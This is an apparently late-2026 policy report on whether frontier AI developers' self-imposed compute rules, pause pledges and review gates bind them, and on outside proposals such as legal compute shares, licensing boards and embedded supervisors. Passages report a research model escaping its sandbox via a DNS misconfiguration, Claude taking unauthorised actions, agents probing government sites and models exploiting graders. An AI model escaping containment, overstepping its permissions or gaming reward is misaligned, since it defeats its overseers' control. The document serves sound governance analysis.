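A developer can also limit its own use of compute by reserving a share for safety research or requiring an internal review before training runs. Because the developer itself controls the compute, it can waive or rewrite these rules when they become burdensome. The only penalty is any reputational damage, loss of staff or legal trouble that follows.

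### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

The promise covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the safety share would shrink as the company bought more. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and went on to use 1,000 over the four years, the promised 20 units would be 2% of the total. The promise also set no schedule, and it didn't guarantee the new team any of the compute, which was promised to a problem that several teams might work on.

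Leike resigned in May 2024, shortly after Sutskever left, and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". That month, Fortune cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it had never received close to 20%. OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it and moved the remaining members to other groups.

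That summer a group of US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge. Altman wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. This version sounds larger because it no longer refers to the company's 2023 compute, but it is easier to satisfy because "safety efforts" could include ordinary product testing and filters against misuse.

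The pledge's original four-year period doesn't end until July 2027, so outsiders can't strictly prove that OpenAI broke it. The team may also have received more chips than it would have without the pledge. Still, executives could refuse the team's requests without publicly withdrawing the pledge, and the public learned of the shortfall only after both of the team's leaders had left.

### Safety shares disclosed in 2026

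Anthropic estimated that safety received 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in one sample week in July 2026, according to The Indian Express. The share was 12% for research driven by AI itself. The 6% excludes compute used to serve customers, so if research took two thirds of Anthropic's compute that week, safety received about 4% of the total. The week may not be typical, since a single large training run can change the shares a lot. In its draft prospectus, the company gave no figure for safety spending and acknowledged that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and researchers.

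OpenAI reportedly moved 5% to 10% of its compute to safety after the Hugging Face break-in. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) described a shift of resources towards safety, but OpenAI's own announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), gives no such share. Such a figure would also leave out the total share of compute devoted to safety. A developer that moved five percentage points could have gone from 1% to 6% or from 10% to 15%, and it could reverse the move once the emergency was over.

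Even an honest best-effort estimate depends on how staff label work that serves both safety and products, such as OpenAI's training to discourage models from exploiting weaknesses in the systems that grade them. If 6% of a developer's research compute goes to work purely on safety and another 5% to work with both purposes, the developer could honestly report 6% or 11%. It could report more if it also counted automated monitoring.

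Outsiders also can't tell from a share of compute which work has priority. Researchers with reserved chips can plan a large experiment, while others may get the same number of hours from spare capacity and lose that capacity whenever a product launch runs late.

Anthropic disclosed its 6% figure without promising to maintain it, so the figure could fall to 3% without anyone having to waive a commitment. If a developer published the figure every quarter, counted the same way each time, its staff and journalists would at least have a chance to notice a decline.

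### Anthropic's promise to pause

Some developers' internal rules withhold compute until a safety requirement is met, instead of dividing it into shares. The best-known example was in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, which matched levels of dangerous capability with the protections each level required. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

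Anthropic had already loosened another part of the policy. In 2023 it had promised to define its fourth safety level, including the warning signs it would test for, by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections but without those detailed tests, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The company replied that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. It had discussed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy on its website, though few people would have looked at it.

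On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone while competitors continued "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Fortune (2026). The new policy commits Anthropic to transparency and to matching its rivals' safety efforts. Anthropic could always change the policy, so the promise had never really bound it, although a board member quoted by Semafor contrasted the new flexibility with "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

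Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and a promise that lapses when they press ahead gives the least protection during a race, when the public would most want it. Kaplan may still be right that pausing alone would achieve little. It is not known whether the old rule would have stopped a particular training run in 2026.

Anthropic now keeps a public log of changes to its safety goals. On 5 May 2026, ten days before the target date for the first phase of its "moonshot" research projects, Anthropic moved the date to 30 September to put the resources into another safety goal first. That may have been the right decision, but logging such changes publicly doesn't make it hard for Anthropic to make them.

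### OpenAI's reviews from research to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes controls at three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a review before internal deployment and another before external deployment. During research it runs in a sandbox with no live internet access. Once staff start using it, it may have access to the internet, Slack and the company's code, so OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on monitoring, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the document. OpenAI acknowledged that these measures would slow its releases.

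The company also controls research jobs through a system called Control Room, described in The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Every research job has its own identifier, and the software running the model checks Control Room before it produces output. If someone has stopped the job, the output ends within 35 seconds. Any job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable. If Control Room itself breaks down, frontier research stops until the system is working again.

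A system that blocks a job is harder for a hurried researcher to ignore than a written policy. OpenAI also checks whether anyone is running models outside Control Room. But the company decides what a safety case has to contain and who approves it. In September 2026, OpenAI still described full safety cases as an aspiration, because nobody yet knows how to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation or nuclear power.

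OpenAI's leaders can also reject their own staff's safety recommendations, and the company's Preparedness Framework allows exceptions. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it said it would consider releasing even a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one, according to Fortune (2025). A developer can also rush its internal review. In 2024, an OpenAI representative acknowledged to The Washington Post that the company had compressed its safety review of GPT-4o into one week.

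### The pauses of August and September 2026

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model in development, might be able to carry out cyberattacks at the framework's "Critical" level. The framework requires safeguards for such a model even during development. OpenAI extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools and required its strictest security for all work with the model. On 18 August a significant number of jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and the company was moving safety research jobs first.

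This is some of the better evidence that a written rule changed how a frontier developer used its compute, because OpenAI had set the threshold more than a year earlier. However, the Hugging Face break-in had already given the company a strong reason to tighten security. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), so it controlled both the rule and its possible replacement.

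The monitoring rules that OpenAI announced that month include a useful default. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity, without having to persuade an executive first.

On 20 September a research model in training exploited a mistake in OpenAI's settings for DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and contacted an outside chatbot. A second model monitoring it detected the breach. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that this was OpenAI's second pause in three months. OpenAI now stops a job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet,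 according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that the September pause had put the company at a competitive disadvantage. They proposed common safety standards so that careful developers would not lose out to others. No outsider had to approve the restart, so OpenAI could have resumed after three days if its leaders had judged the disadvantage too great.

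In August, Anthropic said that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing some new features. Each team had to meet security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs. This made the engineers' time conditional on safety work, much as a compute gate does for compute.

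### Pacing pledges

By then the two companies had endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter on pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of frontier AI capabilities. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed it, according to Fortune (2026). The letter asked the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The essay made only one unilateral promise, to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's so that they could check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments. Amodei left limits on the pace itself to agreements between companies and governments, and wrote that pacing did not mean halting training.

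On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would also wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reported that the company had also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress was unsatisfactory in January.

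He called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used the group's model of AI progress to estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Both could be right, because a company can lose customers by delaying one model for six weeks, but its researchers keep working in the meantime, so the technology as a whole loses much less time.

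The 14-day wait has a larger effect in Lifland's model, provided Anthropic maintains it as AI takes over more of the research. It would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the same group's model, so their result does not independently support Lifland's. The effect is modest because researchers can use the previous model while they wait, and it is usually only slightly worse.

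Anthropic can also easily end the pledge. It adopted the wait "as an experiment", a phrase Häggström (2026) quotes with some exasperation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, and it judges for itself which models advance the frontier. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, although one day's trading is weak evidence about the delay itself.

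### The White House accord

In late September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI (SpaceX's AI business) and Nvidia signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The 308-word accord calls for developers to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own progress, according to the Los Angeles Times article *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*. The accord does not reserve any share of compute for safety. The White House did not directly answer reporters who asked how the administration would monitor compliance.

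Sarah Myers West, a former government adviser on AI, pointed out that the voluntary commitments companies made under President Biden included specific guidelines for testing and transparency, which the accord lacks. The accord may still have had some effect. When OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, it said their work supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But Altman had promised to match Anthropic's pledge on evaluators before the accord existed, and OpenAI was also under pressure over the summer's incidents.

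### Who would notice a waiver

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models could secretly work against the company. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove findings simply because they are unfavourable. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they get less than the employee-level access Altman promised.

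None of the four is responsible for auditing how OpenAI divides its compute. If the company broke another promise like the 20% pledge, the public would probably again have to hear about it from staff, who may be reluctant to speak. In October three safety researchers said that OpenAI had fired them and that "fear and unclear rules" were holding back safety work. OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information.

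| Rule or pledge | Who can waive it | Who would know | What waiving it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20% pledge | OpenAI's leaders | The researchers who go short | Bad publicity and perhaps resignations |
| Anthropic's promise to pause (dropped) | Anthropic | The public, since the policy was published | Criticism |
| OpenAI's stage reviews | OpenAI's leaders, with oversight from a board committee | Staff, the committee and perhaps the assessors | Possible leaks, and legal risk if a published framework covers the decision |
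| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI | Staff at first | The risk of a second escape |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Anthropic | Staff and embedded evaluators | Embarrassment soon after a public promise |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic | Staff and embedded evaluators | Very little, since it is an experiment |
| White House accord | Each company | Unclear, as there is no monitoring plan | Perhaps the administration's goodwill |

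### Limited discretion or good judgement

OpenAI gave up 11 days of work on its best models, and Anthropic delayed its next one by at least six weeks just after listing on the stock market. These decisions are fair evidence that internal rules bind, because a company that kept its safety rules only for show would have avoided them. The controls are also becoming harder to ignore, as OpenAI's research jobs now require an approved safety case and its teams must pause when an alarm goes unexplained.

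The leaders of both companies made sacrifices for safety, but this doesn't show that they had lost the power to decide otherwise. Amodei said that Anthropic delayed its model proactively, and Zvi reads the company's prospectus as having ruled out slowing down unilaterally beyond the embedded evaluators. Anthropic therefore did more than it had told investors it would, which is to its credit, but it could equally have done less. A case in which the leaders wanted to go ahead and couldn't would be better evidence of a binding rule. The nearest known examples are the two delays that OpenAI's safety committee formally requested, but the committee's power comes from the company's legal structure, not from a compute budget.

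The promises that would have most limited leaders' choices held up poorly. OpenAI disbanded the team behind its 20% compute pledge within a year, and Anthropic gave up its promise to pause after two and a half years. Amodei himself wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", a line Zvi quotes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

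The pauses and pledges look mostly like good uses of discretion rather than limits on it. Internal approval gates probably constrain researchers and managers who might otherwise start a risky job without asking. They constrain the executives who decide on the largest runs much less. Anthropic's delay could provide a harder test in January 2027. If a competitor has released a better model by then and the safety work is unfinished, Amodei will have to choose between extending the delay and deciding that the progress is satisfactory.

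## Proposals and models for compute shares and approvals held by outsiders

Developers can waive the compute rules they set for themselves. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would prevent this, either by setting compute shares by law or by giving an outsider the power to block a developer's next step. None is in force at a frontier developer, so the evidence comes from arguments, simulations and measurements of how fast AI is improving.

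### Shares set by law

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is the most detailed scheme for dividing compute, though the group wrote it in about a week and calls it tentative. Under the scheme, the US government would require each frontier company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. At most 5% would be left for capability research, which includes training new models, running experiments and running the AI systems that help with the research.

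These floors are far above what developers do now. A developer might use 30 of every 100 units of compute for customers, 4 for safety and 66 for capability research, which is roughly in line with what Anthropic has disclosed. The rule would cut its capability research to 5 units, and relabelling a few units as safety work would not avoid this cut. The high floor for customer use lets the company keep earning money from chips it is no longer allowed to use for training. Demand is high enough that Anthropic could probably sell much of the extra capacity, though perhaps at lower prices.

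The safety share is harder to enforce because a regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research. The company knows far more about its own projects, and most of them combine the two. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes checking whether the company has published the work. A company that used the 25% for capability research would pay for all the compute, and its competitors would get the results for free. For example, an experiment that costs $10 million might be worth $30 million to a company that keeps the result secret, but only $5 million once every rival can copy it.

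Publishing everything has a cost too. A company that must release all its code may keep its best models and methods out of its safety experiments, which would make the research less relevant to the systems people worry about. The group suggests phasing the rule in:

1. The safety share starts at about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies spend all of it on capabilities.
2. Companies publish all results and code by default, except for things agreed in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture.
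3. Researchers can ask outside auditors for further redactions. The auditors see the complete records and make sure that any advance in capabilities gets published.
4. If the arrangement produces safety progress without too much capability progress, the government raises the share to 25%.

The exceptions are a weak point. A discovery that works only with the company's secret architecture is of little use to rivals even after it is published, so the company would have a reason to use its safety compute for that kind of capability research.

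Auditors would also check the 70%, with access similar to a privileged employee's. The main loophole is that serving customers can also support research. A developer could sell capacity to an outside firm, which would use the developer's model to produce training data and sell it back. To prevent this, the group would ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customer data or records of customers' use. It thinks staff interviews and whistleblower protection might suffice without auditors if the penalties were harsh enough.

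AI Futures Project doesn't think fixed shares are the best policy. Fixed shares provide most of their extra time early, when models are weaker, but the group wants most of it late, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can help more with safety research. Fixed shares are also too blunt to reward some safety decisions. For example, a company should stop using a model it catches trying to shape its successor's goals, but fixed shares don't reward it for doing so.

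The group would prefer to cap each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, for example at 1% a month, as estimated by several outside assessors. But it acknowledges that companies would pressure the assessors, and that a government could abuse such a subjective judgement to punish a company it disliked. Compute shares apply equally to everyone and a breach is easier to prove, which is a considerable advantage after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

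### Gan's model of one developer

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether extra compute for safety research should come from customers or from capability research. Gan models one developer that starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. The model covers the period from the full automation of software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance that people lose control of AI during it. Gan takes both figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

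The risk in any month is

(risk of operating at the current capability level + risk of advancing further) × e^(−S)

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. If H is the total of these monthly risks, the chance of catastrophe over the whole period is 1 − e^(−H), so 75% corresponds to an H of about 1.39. Knowledge reduces every later risk, which means that safety research protects more if it comes early.

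Gan assumes that the value customers get rises with the square root of their compute. Cutting their share from 45% to 35.2% therefore reduces their compute by more than a fifth but the value they get by only 11.5%, which is the loss the main comparisons allow. In the table, capability research keeps its 50% share under every rule, and the last three rules reduce customer value by the same amount.

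| Rule | Safety share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Starting split | 5% | 75% |
| Constant share | 14.8% | 57.7% |
| One change of share | 25.8%, later 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | Over a third at first, falling to 5% | 51.0% |

Early safety spending does best partly because customers lose less when the developer has fewer chips and its models are less useful. The last rule cuts H to about 0.71, roughly half its original value. If the initial risk is 25% instead of 75%, the same rule lowers it to 14%.

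Taking the compute from capability research would slow development and give safety knowledge more time to build up before each new capability arrives. In Gan's baseline, this removes 25% more risk per unit of compute than taking it from customers. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the chips freed when the research ends. Capability research is therefore the better source only if customers could use less than 63.5% of all compute at that point. If they could use 95%, the compute should come from customers, but if they could use no more than the original 45%, some should come from research as well.

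If capability research starts with more than about 64% of the compute, extra safety compute should come from research, regardless of how much customers could eventually use. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, and concludes that extra safety compute there should come from capability research. But the 73% includes free users and internal uses other than research, so research's share could be below 64%.

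These results all come from an assumed scenario. Nobody has measured the 75% risk, and Gan made safety research fairly effective by assumption, setting its productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40%. The model also assumes that the regulator can see how the developer uses its compute and can enforce the split, and that the developer has no aims of its own. The drop from 75% to 51% therefore shows what a compute share might achieve if it were binding, but the model can't test whether a developer would comply.

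Gan also tests what happens when the regulator has to fix the shares before knowing how safety research works. If safety work doesn't advance capabilities, not knowing this adds at most 0.15 percentage points to the risk. The increase can reach 5.9 points if the regulator doesn't know whether safety work advances capabilities, which is the distinction that matters most in the model and the one regulators would find hardest to draw.

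### Compute limits and better algorithms

Halving the share for capability research delays the end of Gan's scenario by only 4.1 months. In the model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, and total compute doubles every six months, so a slowed developer soon has more chips to work with. By this formula, a tenfold cut in the share, from 50% to 5%, would cause a long delay but still less than double the time, from 18 months to about 33. The total would be about 28 months if published safety research helped capabilities as much as another 5% of compute, as the AI Futures Project assumes.

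A fixed share of a growing total also grows. If compute doubled every six months, as Anthropic's spending on it did in the year to mid-2026, the 5 units the rule allows would grow past the original 66 in less than two years.

Better methods weaken a compute limit further, because developers need less compute for the same result. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, a cap left unchanged since 2019 would by 2025 have allowed results that originally needed about 44 times as much compute, which is nearly a doubling every year. But their largest runs used 10^19 operations, one ten-millionth of the 10^26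 in President Biden's reporting rule, so progress at the frontier could be faster or slower.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code, before any reinforcement learning. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since dropped below 0.8. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published the same month, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for the evaluation group METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

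This is good evidence of rapid progress but poor evidence about compute caps. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to AI automating the work. A cap would have blocked the gains from more compute but left much of the gains from better methods, and the published figures don't separate the two. They also cover only 13 models from one company. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, though Zvi doubts it.

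Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The 2023 reporting rule, which used that number as its threshold, would have missed most of them, although they were much more capable than anything that existed when the government chose it. The count includes smaller models, and the most powerful ones may have been above the threshold.

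Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. A limit on loss would account for better pretraining methods, since loss measures the result of training rather than the chips used. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own curve, but objected that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. The figures reported by IT之家 show how much loss leaves out. Anthropic measures capability with its internal version of an index that combines many tests.

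| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. He would rather combine several checks, including tests of finished models, outside auditors working within the company, and a waiting period before a developer uses a new model to build the next one.

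AI's growing role in research could also weaken compute limits. In a survey in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's compute to keep coding agents for three months. This hypothetical trade suggests that agents can make up for a sizeable cut in compute, but the compute they use would have to come out of the AI Futures Project's 5%. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks most of the acceleration probably comes from AI doing the research.

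A compute limit would probably still slow a developer down, but less each year unless someone tightened it. The AI Futures Project wants the government to measure capabilities regularly and adjust the shares. Whoever adjusts them would then have much of the discretion that the developer lost.

### A board that licenses each step

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a board that Congress would authorise to approve or reject the training of any large model at a new compute threshold, and particular research uses of a trained model. Its members would be technical experts under civilian leadership, with the same access to data centres, information and staff as contractors on site.

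The technical team would have to present a safety case before pretraining, before further training, before internal use, and before giving the model access to more systems. The team could take each step only if a supermajority of the board agreed. If the team couldn't make the case, the work would stop. Hastings-Woodhouse expects this to happen because nobody may know how to write a convincing safety case for very advanced models in time. Junior staff could also halt a training run immediately, but a longer halt would need approval from increasingly senior staff.

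The power to refuse would be strong because the design is for a project run by the US government. Such a project would not face the risk of a less careful American company overtaking it. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act might let the president direct so much compute to the project that nobody else in the country could train a frontier model, though it is disputed whether the law would work that way in practice. If it did, the developer would have almost no alternative to the project.

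A private developer in December 2026 has rivals, its own money and its own chips. The board would have the same power over it only if Congress passed a licensing law, which would be a legal ban with exceptions rather than a funding condition. Even then, a government that feared losing to China might appoint board members who rarely refused approval. The board's decisions would also have to be binding. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, one of the models for this proposal, can demand access to US nuclear weapons sites and require the Department of Energy to respond to its recommendations, but the department can reject them.

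As algorithms improve, the same amount of compute produces more capable models, so the board's threshold would need to use "effective compute", which adjusts for better methods. Developers' own safety frameworks already used this measure in 2025. OpenAI's called for new tests whenever effective compute doubled, Anthropic's when it rose fourfold and Google DeepMind's when it rose sixfold. But the adjustment is an estimate, and the developer knows the most about how good its methods are.

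### A supervisor with the power to stop

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose an arrangement that could start without a new law. Each developer would sign a contract that places an independent team inside the company. The team would take a concern first to a named senior manager, then to the company's board and finally to an independent outside body, with a time limit at each stage. If that failed, it could stop a short, published list of actions:

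- starting a training run above a set amount of compute
- releasing a model above a set capability level
- letting AI agents operate outside a sandbox

The person with this power would not report to the chief executive. The developers would all pay into a common fund, and the outside body would pay the supervisors from it, so that no company paid its own supervisors directly. If four developers each contributed $50 million a year and one withdrew in protest, the supervisors would lose a quarter of their funding, whereas supervisors paid directly by that company would lose all of it. Unlike most investors, the supervisors would also hold no shares that could rise in value after a release.

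Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that "rules do not eliminate discretion; they relocate it" into defining, measuring and verifying the trigger. If the contract lets the supervisor stop runs above 10^26 operations, somebody has to decide whether two linked runs count as one, and whether reinforcement learning counts at all. A developer that wins those arguments could keep training while respecting the supervisor's authority. The proposal therefore has the supervisor keep the raw records, verify whether the conditions have been met and publish any override.

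They also expect a half-hearted version to fail. A company could write the list so narrowly that nothing on it ever happened, or influence who joined the team. A supervisor might also have strong powers but not use them, as when the Swiss bank regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years but did not take its most drastic step before the bank collapsed in 2023.

The contract would be weakest when stopping training put years of work at risk, because the developer could withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. Rosenbacke and colleagues want investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to make supervision a condition of doing business with a developer, and they expect legislation to be needed eventually. The power to stop training would take effect only once a set number of developers had joined, so that the first company to sign would not be penalized.

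Linking the contract to funding could also make an investor's job easier, because the investor would only need to confirm that the supervisor was still in place and that the company had obeyed its orders. This is much simpler than judging a safety case. A developer with enough cash would still have little reason to worry about a threat to withhold money.

### Grants held in escrow

Another way to prevent waivers is to automate the decision. Donors to AI safety could put their grants in escrow, where a third party holds the money until the recipient meets the conditions. The recipient would have to supply cryptographic proof of how it had used its compute, backed by sensors on the chips. Software would check the proof and stop payments within milliseconds of a breach.

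If the technology worked, this would bring the chances of detection and enforcement in the penalty formula close to 1. But such grants don't fund frontier developers. Even if detection and enforcement were certain and a developer couldn't replace the money, losing a $100 million grant would cost it only 2% of what it would gain from a release worth $5 billion. Anthropic's cash after its listing was roughly 2,000 times the size of that grant. Stopping a payment in milliseconds also achieves little when the money was meant to fund months of work.

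Escrow might constrain small research groups that depend on grants, but these don't train frontier models. It would be more useful for an investor's tranche of several billion dollars. If the escrow agent could pay only after a named reviewer had signed, the investor could not quietly give in to the developer. The investor and developer could usually still agree to change the terms, so the reviewer would need a contractual right to object to changes.

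### What outsiders can verify

Compute is easier to monitor than most other ingredients of AI. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out that large data centres are hard to hide, that chips can be counted, and that only a few companies make the most advanced ones. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, which inspectors could use to check a developer's account of the training run. Cloud providers can often tell training from inference.

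Those methods are best at establishing how much compute a developer has and whether a very large training run took place. A rule about compute shares requires more detailed knowledge of how the chips are used.

| What the auditor has to establish | Useful evidence | Likely evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute | Chip purchases, leases and electricity use | Undeclared sites |
| Share that serves outside customers | Bills and internal logs | Sales to a firm that returns training data |
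| Share spent on published safety research | Published results, compared with internal records | Redacting the most useful methods |
| Which models do AI research | Records of what each agent did | Labelling research as testing or monitoring |

AI Futures Project thinks government-backed auditors inside the companies would be enough for rules within one country. Software could make their checks harder to cheat. Some chips have a sealed area that can certify which program they ran, and a zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement about a computation is true without revealing the underlying data. The group believes a company could defeat these tools only by physically tampering with its own data centres, which the group considers unlikely. An agreement between countries would need more robust hardware, such as devices that record the traffic between chips, because a state has more ways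 to cheat than a company.

None of these tools can show what research is for. A certified record might prove that a developer ran a particular program on 10,000 chips for a week, but an expert would have to judge whether the program made models safer, more capable or both. Under the publication rule, nobody would have to make that judgement for most safety work, but auditors would have to make it whenever a company asked to keep something secret.

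Developers' own compute accounts are not ready for an audit either. Gan notes that Anthropic plans and assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". An auditor today could count the chips but would have to rely on staff to say what most of them were doing. The AI Futures Project suggests a trial with a safety share of 5% to 20%, or failing that, a trial of the checks alone before the government enforces any share.
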